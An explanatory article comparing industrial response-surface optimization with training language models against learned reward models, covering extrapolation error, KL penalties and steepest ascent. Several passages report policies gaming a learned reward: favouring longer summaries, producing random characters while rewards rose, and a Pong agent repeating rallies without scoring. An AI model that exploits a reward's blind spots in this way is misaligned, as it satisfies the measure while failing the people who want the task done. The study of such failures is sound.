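# Optimizing a learned objective past the edge of its data

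## What is a learned objective, and what does it mean to optimize it beyond its data?

A learned objective is a function that people fit to data and then maximize. Since the 1950s, industrial engineers have fitted simple formulas to the results of a few trials and used them to choose better settings for a process. AI laboratories now do something similar on a much larger scale when they fit a neural network to human judgements and then train a language model to score highly on it. In both fields, the search for a high score tends to lead beyond the data, where the fitted function is least reliable.

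*Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis*, a textbook chapter on industrial experiments, works through a case from chip manufacturing, where a stream of plasma etches a sample. The engineers want an etch rate close to 1000 ångströms per minute. They can adjust the gap between two electrodes and the electrical power. They run one trial at each combination of two gaps (1.2 and 1.6 centimetres) and two powers (275 and 325 watts), and four more at the midpoint. The best of the eight trials reaches 890. The engineers fit a plane to the results and use it to look for a better setting.

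In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a language model that writes good summaries of Reddit posts. No formula defines a good summary, so they showed paid labelers pairs of summaries of the same post and asked which was better. They gathered 64,832 of these comparisons and fitted a neural network to them. This network, the reward model, takes a post and a summary and returns a single score. They then trained a language model to write summaries that score highly.

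### Fitting a surface to trials

The engineer's method comes from the British chemical company ICI. Box (1999), in *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II*, recalled that in 1948 the chemists there said they had already tried statistically designed experiments and that they didn't work. The chemists had run a single enormous experiment covering every factor over its whole range, which they had to plan when they knew least about the process. George Box and the chemist K.B. Wilson proposed a series of small experiments instead. After each one, the experimenter fits a simple formula that only has to hold locally, and makes extra runs to check whatever looks promising. Box and Wilson (1951), in *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions*, offered the method for work in which experiments follow one another and the measurement error is fairly small.

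In the etching example, the inputs are the gap and the power, and the response is the etch rate. The relation between them is called the response surface. If the inputs are directions on a map, the response is the height of the ground, and the engineers have eight slightly inaccurate readings of that height.

Before fitting anything, they rescale each input so that its lowest setting in the trials becomes −1 and its highest +1. Here x₁ = (gap − 1.4)/0.2 and x₂ = (power − 300)/25. *Response-Surface Methods in R, Using rsm*, the guide to a statistics package, explains that this coding matters because the direction in which a fitted surface climbs fastest depends on the units of the inputs. Distance also depends on the units, so nobody can say whether 10 watts is a bigger move than 1 millimetre without first fixing a scale. In coded units, 10 watts is 0.4 and 1 millimetre is 0.5.

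The simplest formula is a first-order polynomial, which for two inputs is a plane:

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

The hat on the y marks a prediction. Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predictions and measurements. With trials as evenly spaced as these the arithmetic is short. The constant b₀ is the average of all eight results. The coefficient b₁ is half the difference between the average at the two wide-gap corners (700) and the average at the two narrow-gap corners (832.5). The fitted plane is

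ŷ = 758.75 − 66.25x₁ + 43.75x₂

A second-order polynomial adds terms in x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂, which let the surface bend. The university lecture notes *Response Surfaces* justify both formulas as Taylor approximations, because a smooth function looks like a plane over a short enough distance and like a quadratic over a somewhat longer one. Training slides from NIST, the American standards institute, compare the search to climbing a mountain, where the slope describes the ground well enough far from the top but the curvature is needed near it. This matters for maximization because a plane has no top.

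The fitted surface differs from the true one because of two kinds of error, noise and model bias. The four midpoint trials used identical settings but gave 745, 760, 780 and 720. That scatter is noise, and averaging over more trials reduces it. Model bias arises because the formula has the wrong shape, so repeating the same trials doesn't reduce it. Suppose the true response to a single input is 10 + 4x − 3x², and perfect measurements at −1, 0 and +1 give 3, 10 and 11. The least-squares line is 8 + 4x, which gives 8 at the midpoint, where the truth is 10. Repeating the three trials would produce the same line and the same error.

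Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, asked whether noise or bias should decide where the trials go. An experimenter worried only about noise would spread the trials as widely as possible, because wider spacing gives a more precise estimate of the slope. Box and Draper considered a straight line fitted over the range −1 to +1 when the true relationship is quadratic. If bias is the only concern, the best typical distance of the trials from the centre is 0.58, and when noise and bias contribute equally, it rises only to 0.62. They suggested that statisticians' preoccupation with noise might be a mistake, and that anyone who had to ignore one of the two errors might do better to ignore noise.

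The design region is the range of settings that the trials cover, here a square with a trial at each corner. The equipment can also run at many settings outside it. Box and Draper called the full range of possible settings the operability region, and remarked that experimenters often know its limits only vaguely. Extrapolation is prediction at a point outside the region that the data cover.

The etching engineers need an etch rate of 1000, but the plane never rises above 868.75 inside the square, so they have to extrapolate. They can't tell from the plane where to stop, because its height keeps increasing as the gap shrinks. At x₁ = −7 the gap is zero and the electrodes touch, yet the formula still predicts an etch rate of 1222.5 at medium power. The engineers have to set the limit themselves, and in practice they move a modest distance along the path of steepest ascent and measure again.

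### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that learned rewards could work with large neural networks. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, but for many tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, nobody can write down the reward. The researchers had a person watch pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and choose the better one. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach the backflip. Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summarizing text. People preferred the summaries from their model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

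A comparison gives no number to fit, only a winner and a loser. The standard way round this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring response a to response b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

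Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. To train the reward model, the laboratory adjusts the network to minimize the average over all comparisons of

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the labeler picks the response that scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if the labeler picks the other one. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other or reverses their order. The formula uses only differences between scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike an etch rate of 890.

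Despite its size, the reward model resembles the engineer's plane. A language model converts a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Meta's LLaMA 7B, and the reward is a weighted sum of that list. The plane is a weighted sum of three numbers, 1, x₁ and x₂. Liu and colleagues show that if the list stays fixed, fitting the weights is logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no data. Statisticians have also fitted response surfaces with a generalized Bradley-Terry model, in a paper cited by *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). The likeness is looser in practice, because laboratories train the whole network and the list changes along with the weights.

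Reward models also make systematic errors. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit shortened the summary, their larger reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. This error favors longer summaries, and a language model trained with the reward model can learn to write them.

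### Optimizing a language model against the reward

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and in doing so gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The policy, written π, is this probability distribution for the model being trained. The reference policy, π_ref, is the distribution for the model from which training starts. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries.

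The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n optimizes the score more strongly.

The alternative is reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, then raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. It also limits the size of each update so the policy changes gradually.

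Many small updates can still add up to a large change, and researchers measure the total with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The sum runs over all possible responses y. Take a prompt with only three possible responses, and two policies that have moved away from the reference in different ways:

| Response | Reference policy | Policy A | Policy B |
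|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Longer summary | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Random characters | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.19 | 1.61 |

Both policies have halved the probability of the short summary. Policy A moved that probability to something the reference policy often writes, which adds little to its KL divergence. Policy B writes random characters half the time, and that line contributes 0.5 × log(0.50/0.01) = 1.96 to its sum (the other two lines are negative). KL divergence is large when a policy often produces responses the reference policy almost never produces. In a long response, the tokens' contributions add up, so a slight shift at each of a thousand tokens can also produce a large divergence.

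Stiennon and colleagues built this measure into the quantity they maximized:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Averaged over the policy's own responses, the subtracted term is β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, where β sets how heavily that distance counts. They included this penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its responses similar to those in the reward model's training data. For the second purpose, the formula uses distance from the reference policy as a stand-in for distance from the data.

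### The difficulty the two cases share

In ordinary prediction, the inputs don't depend on the model's predictions. A spam filter doesn't affect which emails arrive, and its accuracy on a held-out sample is a fair guide to its accuracy next week. In optimization, the search selects inputs with high predicted scores, whether or not those predictions are right. It can therefore lead people to rely on the fitted function where the data give little reason to trust it.

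Unfamiliar inputs alone don't necessarily make a reward model unreliable. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). However, nobody had selected these summaries for scoring highly on the reward model.

A learned reward is less reliable when a policy is free to search for high scores. In early runs described in *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), the policy soon produced empty lines, random characters and unfinished words, while its rewards and KL divergence rose. Christiano and colleagues found a subtler failure when they fitted the reward only to comparisons from the start of training. The reward model had learned only part of what makes for good play from those early clips,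 and an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, repeating the same rally endlessly.

We don't know how much of the engineer's experience carries over to language models, and two differences give reason for doubt. The first is the size of the input. The etching process has two dials, while the summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' task had up to 48 tokens and today's language models write responses of thousands. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows more than 10^225 strings of 48 tokens, and the comparison data contained fewer than 130,000 summaries. The engineer can easily see whether a setting lies inside the square, but nobody knows how to draw the corresponding boundary around a collection of texts. Labelers have read almost none of the responses a policy writes, whether good or bad.

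The other difference is that the measurement is a human judgement. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers carefully, and the labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. When fitting their model, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Some of the disagreement is noise, which more comparisons would average out. Where people really do disagree, one must first decide, as Liu and colleagues observe, whether to estimate an average preference, a group's preference or one person's. Labelers can also share a mistake. Stiennon and colleagues took extra care with their labelers because an earlier project had produced summaries that its labelers rated highly but its researchers thought were fairly poor.

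## How quickly does a fitted surface lose accuracy outside its data?

The etching engineers want a rate of 1000, but their fitted plane reaches it only outside the square where they ran their trials. At medium power, the plane reaches 1000 at x₁ = −3.64, a gap of about 0.67 centimetres. The usual formula gives that prediction a standard error of 47, which covers only the noise in the eight trials. The formula assumes that the true surface is a plane, and nobody has measured anything outside the square to check.

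How fast accuracy falls depends mostly on what one assumes about the true function. The most generous assumption, and the easiest to start with, is that the fitted formula has the right shape and noise is the only source of error.

### Prediction variance and leverage

Write the settings of a run as a column of numbers x that starts with a 1 for the constant term, so that a run with two inputs is x = (1, x₁, x₂). Stack the runs as the rows of a matrix X and their results as a column y. With a prime for the transpose, the least-squares coefficients are

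b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y

Suppose each result carries independent noise with variance σ². The coefficients are weighted sums of the results, so their variances and covariances follow from the weights:

Var(b) = (X′X)⁻¹X′ (σ²I) X(X′X)⁻¹ = σ²(X′X)⁻¹

The prediction at a new point x is x′b, and therefore

Var(ŷ(x)) = σ² x′(X′X)⁻¹x

The precision of a prediction doesn't depend on the results y, so an engineer who knows roughly how noisy the process is can calculate it anywhere on the surface before running any trials.

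The simplest case is a straight line fitted to N runs, half of them at −1 and half at +1. Here X′X has N in both diagonal places and zeros elsewhere, and the variance is

Var(ŷ(x)) = σ²(1 + x²)/N

In the variance factor 1 + x², the 1 comes from uncertainty about the height of the line and the x² from uncertainty about its slope. The variance doubles between the centre and the edge of the data at x = 1, and at x = 4 it is 17 times its value at the centre. Far from the data, the standard error grows roughly in proportion to the distance from the centre.

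Statisticians call x′(X′X)⁻¹x the leverage of the point x. *Leverage*, a set of university course notes, describes it as a measure of how far a point lies from the centre of the data. If the formula has a constant term, every run in the data has a leverage between 1/n and 1, and the average is p/n, where n is the number of runs and p the number of coefficients. The leverage of a new point is also at least 1/n but has no upper limit. In the etching experiment, leverage is 0.125 at the midpoint, 0.625 at the corners, 3.4 where the plane predicts 1000, and 12.4 where the electrodes touch.

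### Hidden extrapolation

It is easy to see whether a setting lies outside the data when there is only one input, but with several inputs, a point can be within the range of each and still be far from any combination anyone has measured.

The course notes give the strength, specific gravity (a measure of density) and moisture content of ten wooden beams. The specific gravities run from 0.406 to 0.604 and the moisture contents from 8.8 to 11.1. The denser beams tend to be drier. A beam with a specific gravity of 0.60 and a moisture content of 11.0 is within both ranges, but none of the ten is both that dense and that damp. Its leverage is 1.23, about twice the largest leverage among the ten beams (0.60).

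The standard rule classes a new point as an extrapolation if its leverage is higher than that of every run in the data. This works because leverage rises outward from the centre, so no point inside the smallest convex shape around the data can exceed the highest leverage in the data.

A point can have lower leverage than the outermost runs and still lie outside the data. Curves of equal leverage are ellipses, and an ellipse drawn through the outermost runs also encloses areas with no runs. In the etching experiment, the point x₁ = 1.2, x₂ = 0 is outside the square, but its leverage of 0.485 is lower than that of the corners. The rule also misses gaps within the data. A line fitted to runs at −1 and +1 has its lowest leverage at zero, where there are no measurements.

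Hidden extrapolation matters a great deal in optimization because a search can lead to it without anyone intending it. Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022), in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, fitted a linear model of disease progression to ten measurements on diabetes patients. The model did reasonably well on 133 held-out patients, explaining 44% of the variation. They then used software to search for the highest predicted value while keeping each measurement within its observed range. The resulting point had a leverage of 8.62, compared with a maximum of 0.18 among the patients used for the fit. It combined high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is impossible because the total includes LDL.

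Ash and colleagues extended the check to other machine learning models by directly measuring a point's distance from the centre of the data. For these models, that distance no longer determines the variance of the prediction. The check also became weaker with more inputs. In simulations with 100 inputs and far fewer observations, it often failed to flag extrapolated points.

### What the best design can achieve

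Someone who knows in advance which point outside the data matters can place the runs to reduce the variance of the prediction there. For a straight line and a target of x = 2, splitting N runs evenly between −1 and +1 gives a variance of 5σ²/N. Putting three quarters of the runs at +1 and the rest at −1 lowers it to 4σ²/N.

Paul Hoel and A. Levine solved the general problem in 1964. Suppose the true function is a polynomial of degree n, and the experimenter can take N measurements anywhere between −1 and +1. However well the experimenter places them, the variance of the prediction at a point x outside that interval is at least

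(σ²/N) Tₙ(x)²

Here Tₙ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree n. The first four are x, 2x² − 1, 4x³ − 3x and 8x⁴ − 8x² + 1. Each stays between −1 and +1 on the interval and climbs steeply outside it. The table gives Tₙ(x)² at three distances.

| Degree of polynomial | x = 1.1 | x = 1.5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 12 | 49 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 81 | 676 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 552 | 9,409 |

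These figures also tell an engineer how many runs a fit requires. With a cubic, the engineer needs 676 well-placed runs inside the interval to predict the response at x = 2 as precisely as one run at x = 2 would measure it. A polynomial of degree 4 requires 9,409 runs for the same precision at x = 2, but only about nine at x = 1.1.

Broniatowski and Celant (2018), in *Some overview on unbiased interpolation and extrapolation designs*, retrace the proof and repeat Hoel and Levine's own example, a cubic with 52 runs and a target of x = 2. The best places for the runs are −1, −½, ½ and 1. A cubic is fixed by its values at four points, and its value at 2 is the following sum of those four values:

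−2.5 f(−1) + 6 f(−½) − 10 f(½) + 7.5 f(1)

The same multipliers apply to the average result at each place, so an error of 0.1 in the average at ½ becomes an error of 1 in the prediction. The best design divides the runs in proportion to the sizes of the multipliers, which gives 5, 12, 20 and 15 runs. The sizes add up to 26, which is T₃(2), and with σ = 1 the variance of the prediction is 26²/52 = 13. Four equally spaced places with 13 runs each would give a variance of about 20. Even with the best design, the standard error after 52 runs is 3.6 times the noise in a single measurement.

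No arrangement of the measurements can avoid this, as Bos, Levenberg and Ortega-Cerdà (2019) prove briefly in *Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth*. The smallest possible variance at the target, in units of σ²/N, is the square of the largest value a polynomial of the given degree can reach there while staying between −1 and +1 wherever the experimenter can measure. The result holds for any number of inputs and for regions of any shape. Polynomials that stay small throughout the data can be huge outside it, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether the true function includes a small multiple of one.

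Other kinds of formula have the same problem. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1965), in *On a Theorem of Hoel and Levine on Extrapolation Designs*, extended the theorem from polynomials to regressions built on Chebyshev systems, which are families of functions, such as sums of exponentials, in which a combination of n members can cross zero at most n − 1 times, as with polynomials. They also worked out which other quantities, besides the value at an outside point, an experimenter estimates best by measuring at the same places. They used methods from game theory, and Hoel (1966), in *A Simple Solution for Optimal Chebyshev Regression Extrapolation*, derived the extrapolation result more simply.

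All these results require the experimenter to know the form of the function. Broniatowski and Celant call knowing the degree a strong assumption, and few engineers know enough to make it.

### When only smoothness is known

In *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions* (2016), Demanet and Townsend asked what extrapolation is possible when the function's formula is unknown. They assumed that the function is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, and that its values at equally spaced points between −1 and +1 are known to within ε.

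Their answer depends on how far the function stays well behaved when x is allowed to be a complex number. Draw an ellipse in the complex plane with its foci at −1 and +1, and enlarge it until it touches a place where the function breaks down. Let ρ be the sum of its half-width and half-height. If the function also stays within a known bound inside the ellipse, then with enough measurements the error at an outside point x shrinks in proportion to

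ε^α(x), where α(x) = 1 − log(x + √(x² − 1)) / log ρ

apart from a factor that depends on x and slowly varying terms in ε. The exponent α is 1 at the edge of the data, where the error is proportional to the measurement error. It falls to zero at x = (ρ + 1/ρ)/2, where the ellipse crosses the real line. Beyond that distance smoothness of this kind gives no control over the error.

Their main example is the bell-shaped curve 1/(1 + x²), which is undefined where x² = −1, at the imaginary points i and −i. The ellipse through those points has a half-height of 1 and a half-width of √2, so ρ is 2.414 and the extrapolation error can be controlled only up to x = 1.414. The curve does not visibly change there. Its value is one third, and it keeps falling gently. The last column of the table shows how many times more accurate the measurements must become to reduce the extrapolation error tenfold.

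| x | Exponent α | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | about 100 |
| 1.2 | 0.29 | about 2,500 |
| 1.3 | 0.14 | about 11 million |
| 1.4 | 0.02 | about 10⁶¹ |

Demanet and Townsend reach this accuracy with ordinary least squares by choosing the polynomial's degree carefully. A low degree misses some of the function's shape, while each extra degree magnifies the measurement error by a factor of x + √(x² − 1), the rate at which Chebyshev polynomials grow. For the bell-shaped curve and measurement errors of one in a million, the best degree is about 15, and the fit needs roughly a thousand measurements. The prediction at x = 1.2 is then accurate to about 0.02.

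More measurements wouldn't improve accuracy outside the data if the errors can follow any pattern within their limit. A miscalibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every time, and so are labelers who share a mistake. If the errors are independent and random, averaging reduces them, but only by a factor of the square root of the number of measurements.

No other method can do better by more than a constant factor. To prove this, Demanet and Townsend construct a function that stays within ε of zero throughout the data and then grows outside it as fast as their error formula allows. If every measurement is zero, the true function could be either zero or this one. Any prediction at x will be wrong in one of the two cases by at least half the difference between them at x.

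Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, restates such results in terms of digits: someone who knows the function to d digits inside the data knows it to αd digits outside. He also shows that without a bound on the function's size, imperfect measurements, however accurate, put no limit on its value elsewhere. If the bound holds only in a narrow channel around the line of extrapolation, the number of correct digits falls by a factor of ten over each distance of about 1.5 times the channel's half-width. Getting 3 correct digits a little over six half-widths out would require starting with 45,000.

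These are worst cases over a class of functions, and particular functions can be extrapolated much more accurately. *Applications of AAA rational approximation* (2025) fits a ratio of two polynomials to 50 values of (2 − x)^−0.4 between −1 and +1. The fit is correct to six digits at x = −4, although Demanet and Townsend's guarantee for this function ends at x = −2. This accuracy required a suitable type of formula and data with almost no error, which the etching engineers don't have.

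### When the formula is wrong

Engineers rarely fit a formula of the optimal degree for an analytic function. They fit a plane or a quadratic because it is simple and they can afford few trials, and they know it is only roughly right. Statisticians add up the two resulting errors as follows, where η(x) is the true response and E denotes an average over the noise:

E[ŷ(x) − η(x)]² = Var(ŷ(x)) + [E ŷ(x) − η(x)]²

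The first term on the right is the prediction variance, and the second is the squared bias. Box and Draper averaged both over the region the experimenter cares about, calling the results V and B, and looked for the design with the smallest total. They assumed that the model is always somewhat wrong. Even when the variance was four times the squared bias, the best spread of the runs for fitting a straight line was 0.72, still close to 0.58, the best spread when only bias is considered. They concluded that the design should be chosen mainly to reduce bias.

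Kiefer and several of his collaborators instead paid less attention to bias and concentrated on reducing the variance, as Mukhopadhyay and Khuri (2008) recount in *A new graphical approach for comparing response surface designs*. That choice is attractive in practice because an experimenter can calculate the relative variance of two designs in advance, while the bias depends on coefficients that nobody has estimated.

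Box and Draper's averages cover only the region of interest. There is much more reason to worry about bias outside the data. Suppose the true response is x − 0.25x², which peaks at 1 when x = 2. An engineer makes 16 runs, eight at x = −1 and eight at x = +1, with a noise of 0.1. The true values there are −1.25 and 0.75, so apart from noise the fitted line is −0.25 + x.

| x | Line | Truth | Error | Standard error |
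|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0 | 3.75 | 0.10 |

At x = 4 the line is wrong by 36 standard errors. The bias is 0.25(x² − 1), so its square grows with the fourth power of distance, while the variance grows only with the second power. Making 1,600 runs at the same two settings would cut the standard error to 0.01 without reducing the bias. An engineer who followed this line to find a maximum would go past the true peak and keep going.

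The 16 results don't reveal the curvature, because a line can pass exactly through two averages and the scatter around each average is ordinary noise. To find it, the engineer needs runs at the centre. Suppose six of the 16 runs are at each end and four are at zero. Apart from noise, the centre runs average 0 and the two ends together average −0.25. The standard error of that difference is 0.058, so the gap is more than four times what noise would typically produce.

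Centre runs help only if the engineer acts on them. Fitting a line to the new set of 16 would give 3.81 at x = 4, slightly worse than before. Mukhopadhyay and Khuri found something similar within the range of the data. They fitted a first-order formula to three-input designs with zero, one, two and five centre runs, and the extra runs improved predictions near the centre but not near the perimeter.

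Fitting a quadratic to the new runs removes the bias, so the prediction at x = 4 is centred on the true value of 0, with a standard error of 0.89. The line's standard error was almost nine times smaller because the line has no curvature coefficient, so its standard error leaves out uncertainty about curvature. Choosing the prediction with the smaller standard error would therefore mean choosing the biased one.

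The same thing happens with real data on the ten wooden beams. The course notes fit a formula that is linear in specific gravity and moisture, then add a squared term for moisture, which cuts the typical residual from 0.28 to 0.11. For a beam with a specific gravity of 0.5 and a moisture content of 10, well inside the data, the linear formula predicts a strength of 11.9 and the one with the squared term predicts 12.3. At a moisture content of 14, the linear formula predicts 10.8, with a standard error of 0.52, and the other predicts 2.0. None of the ten beams was nearly that damp, so the second formula's better fit inside the data doesn't prove that its prediction is right. A neural network's predictions outside its data also depend on the network's form.

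The etching engineers made four centre runs, which average 751, while the four corner runs average 766. The difference of 15 estimates the curvature. Its standard error is 18, so the results are compatible with a flat surface and also with a true curvature of 15 in either direction. If a curvature of that size came entirely from the gap, the etch rate at x₁ = −3.64 would be about 190 higher or lower than the 1000 that the plane predicts. The prediction's standard error of 47 doesn't include any error from curvature. A single trial at that gap would measure the etch rate with a standard error of 25, without any assumption about the shape of the surface.

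## How do industrial experimenters move beyond the region they have sampled?

The etching engineers can use their plane to choose a direction without trusting its predictions far outside the square. They take a step beyond the square, run a trial there, and use the result to decide whether to take another. Box and Wilson called this method steepest ascent.

### Steepest ascent

A plane has no highest point, so the engineers look for the highest point at a fixed distance r from the centre of their trials:

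maximize b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ, subject to x₁² + … + xₘ² = r²

To solve this, they subtract λ(x₁² + … + xₘ² − r²) from the prediction and set the derivative for each input to zero. This gives bᵢ − 2λxᵢ = 0, so each input moves in proportion to its own slope. If b is the list of slopes and ‖b‖ its length, √(b₁² + … + bₘ²), the highest point is

x = r b/‖b‖

As r grows, these points form a straight line outward from the centre, and the prediction rises by ‖b‖ for each unit of distance. Like a trust region in numerical optimization, the sphere keeps the search where the fitted formula is reasonably accurate.

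In the etching example, the slopes are −66.25 for the gap and 43.75 for the power. Each step along the path narrows the gap by 0.2 centimetres and adds 16.5 watts. *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* gives the results of a trial at each of the first three steps. The standard errors cover only the noise in the original eight trials.

| Step | Gap (cm) | Power (W) | Predicted rate | Standard error | Observed rate |
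|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 316.5 | 854 | 17 | 845 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 333.0 | 949 | 31 | 950 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 349.5 | 1,044 | 46 | 1,040 |

The third trial was 3.6 coded units from the centre, more than twice as far out as the corners of the square, and the plane's prediction was off by only 4. Extrapolation worked here, though the engineers had some luck, since all three errors are well below 25, the typical noise in a single trial.

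The engineers couldn't have known this in advance, because their first eight trials hadn't ruled out curvature that could move the third result by about 130 in either direction. The trials along the path made a shift that large unlikely.

The first trial was a confirmation run, made to check a prediction. Its result of 845 was lower than the 890 reached in one of the original trials, but it was close to the predicted 854, which gave the engineers a reason to continue. By the third step they had passed their target of 1000. The usual advice at that point is to run a new small experiment around the best setting before going farther, because the slopes there may be different.

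### A path that goes past the peak

In NIST's *Single response*, a handbook example about a chemical process, the plane did much worse. The process runs at 200°C for 200 minutes, and the engineer wants a higher yield. Four corner runs and five centre runs give

ŷ = 40.64 − 1.29x₁ + 11.14x₂

where x₁ is temperature in units of 30°C and x₂ is time in units of 50 minutes, both measured from the current settings. NIST recommends steepest ascent only if curvature and interactions are small compared with the slopes, and the tests found no significant sign of either. The engineer then lengthened the reaction by 50 minutes at a time and lowered the temperature by 3.5°C with each step. NIST lists the observed yields, and the predictions below come from the plane.

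| Step | Time (minutes) | Predicted yield (%) | Observed yield (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 51.9 | 56.2 |
| 2 | 300 | 63.2 | 71.5 |
| 3 | 350 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 400 | 85.8 | 72.3 |
| 5 | 450 | 97.1 | 72.1 |

By the fifth step, the yield predicted by the plane was 25 percentage points too high. A sixth step would have taken the reaction to 500 minutes, which is still within the plant's safety limits. The plane predicts a yield of 108% there.

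The curvature test didn't detect the problem because it compared runs that were close together. If the true surface bends downward by 1 point for each squared unit of x₂, that alone would account for the error at the fifth step. Within the original square, however, this bend would separate the corner average from the centre average by only 1 point, and the standard error of that difference is 5. A lack-of-fit test can show that a plane is wrong within the sampled region, but passing it doesn't make a long extrapolation safe.

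The engineer stopped after two consecutive drops. It isn't obvious how many drops to wait for, because a single low result may be noise. When the engineer later ran the third setting five more times, the yields ranged from 62 to 79. According to *Stopping rules for steepest ascent in experimental optimization*, some practitioners stop at the first drop and more cautious ones wait for three in a row. Myers and Khuri have proposed a formal stopping rule.

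The engineer then made four corner runs around the third setting. A plane fitted to the results has a slope of −11.1 for temperature and 1.6 for time. The best way to raise the yield is now to cool the reaction, rather than run it for longer as at the old centre. In coded units, the path has turned by about 75 degrees. The new experiment also showed signs of curvature, so NIST's next step is to fit a quadratic.

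### How reliable the direction is

The slopes are estimates, so the path's direction is uncertain. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a confidence cone around the fitted path.

Suppose the true direction makes an angle θ with the fitted one. The part of b at right angles to the true direction has length ‖b‖ sin θ, and it must come entirely from noise. With m inputs there are m − 1 such sideways directions. If every slope has the same standard error s_b, the 95% cone contains the directions for which

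‖b‖² sin²θ ≤ (m − 1) s_b² F

Here F is the 95% point of the F distribution, which is commonly used to compare two variances. Its two degrees-of-freedom values are m − 1, for the sideways part, and the degrees of freedom of the noise estimate.

*Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* works through a case with slopes of 3 and −1.5, each with a variance of 0.25. With four degrees of freedom for the noise, F is 7.71. The squared length of b is 9 + 2.25 = 11.25, so sin²θ can be at most 0.25 × 7.71/11.25 = 0.171. The cone therefore extends about 24 degrees on each side of the path and rules out roughly 86% of all directions.

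The etching data happen to give almost the same angle. The gain from a step is proportional to cos θ, so with an error of 24 degrees the engineers would still get 91% of the best possible gain. But the sideways error grows with distance. At the third step, the edge of the cone is about 1.5 coded units from the fitted path, more than the half-width of the original square.

NIST calculates a much wider cone for the chemical process, 52 degrees on each side, and an error that large would lose almost 40% of the gain. When the cone is wide, NIST advises taking short steps or making more runs in the current region to get a better direction. NIST's calculation also treats the surface as a plane. The new path's turn of 75 degrees falls outside the cone because the cone describes only the slopes around the old centre.

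### Ridge analysis

Near a peak, a plane no longer fits well enough, so engineers fit a quadratic, which requires at least three levels of every input. The usual choice is a central composite design, which consists of corner runs, centre runs and two further runs along the axis of each input. Myers, Khuri and Carter (1986), in *Response Surface Methodology*, point out that this design suits step-by-step work. Engineers can make the corner and centre runs first, check for curvature, and add the axis runs only if they find some.

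In matrix form the fitted quadratic is

ŷ = b₀ + x′b + x′Bx

The matrix B has the coefficients of the squared terms on its diagonal and half of each cross-term coefficient in the other places. The surface is level at a single point, the stationary point

x_s = −½B⁻¹b

The eigenvalues of B are the curvatures along the surface's principal axes. If all are negative, the stationary point is a maximum. If some are positive and others negative, it is a saddle, from which the surface rises in some directions and falls in others.

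*Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* describes a simple case, an experiment on temperature and concentration. The stationary point is inside the data at (0.63, −0.06), with a predicted conversion of 82.8%. The 95% intervals for both eigenvalues are entirely below zero, which is good evidence of a real peak, so the engineer can make a confirmation run there.

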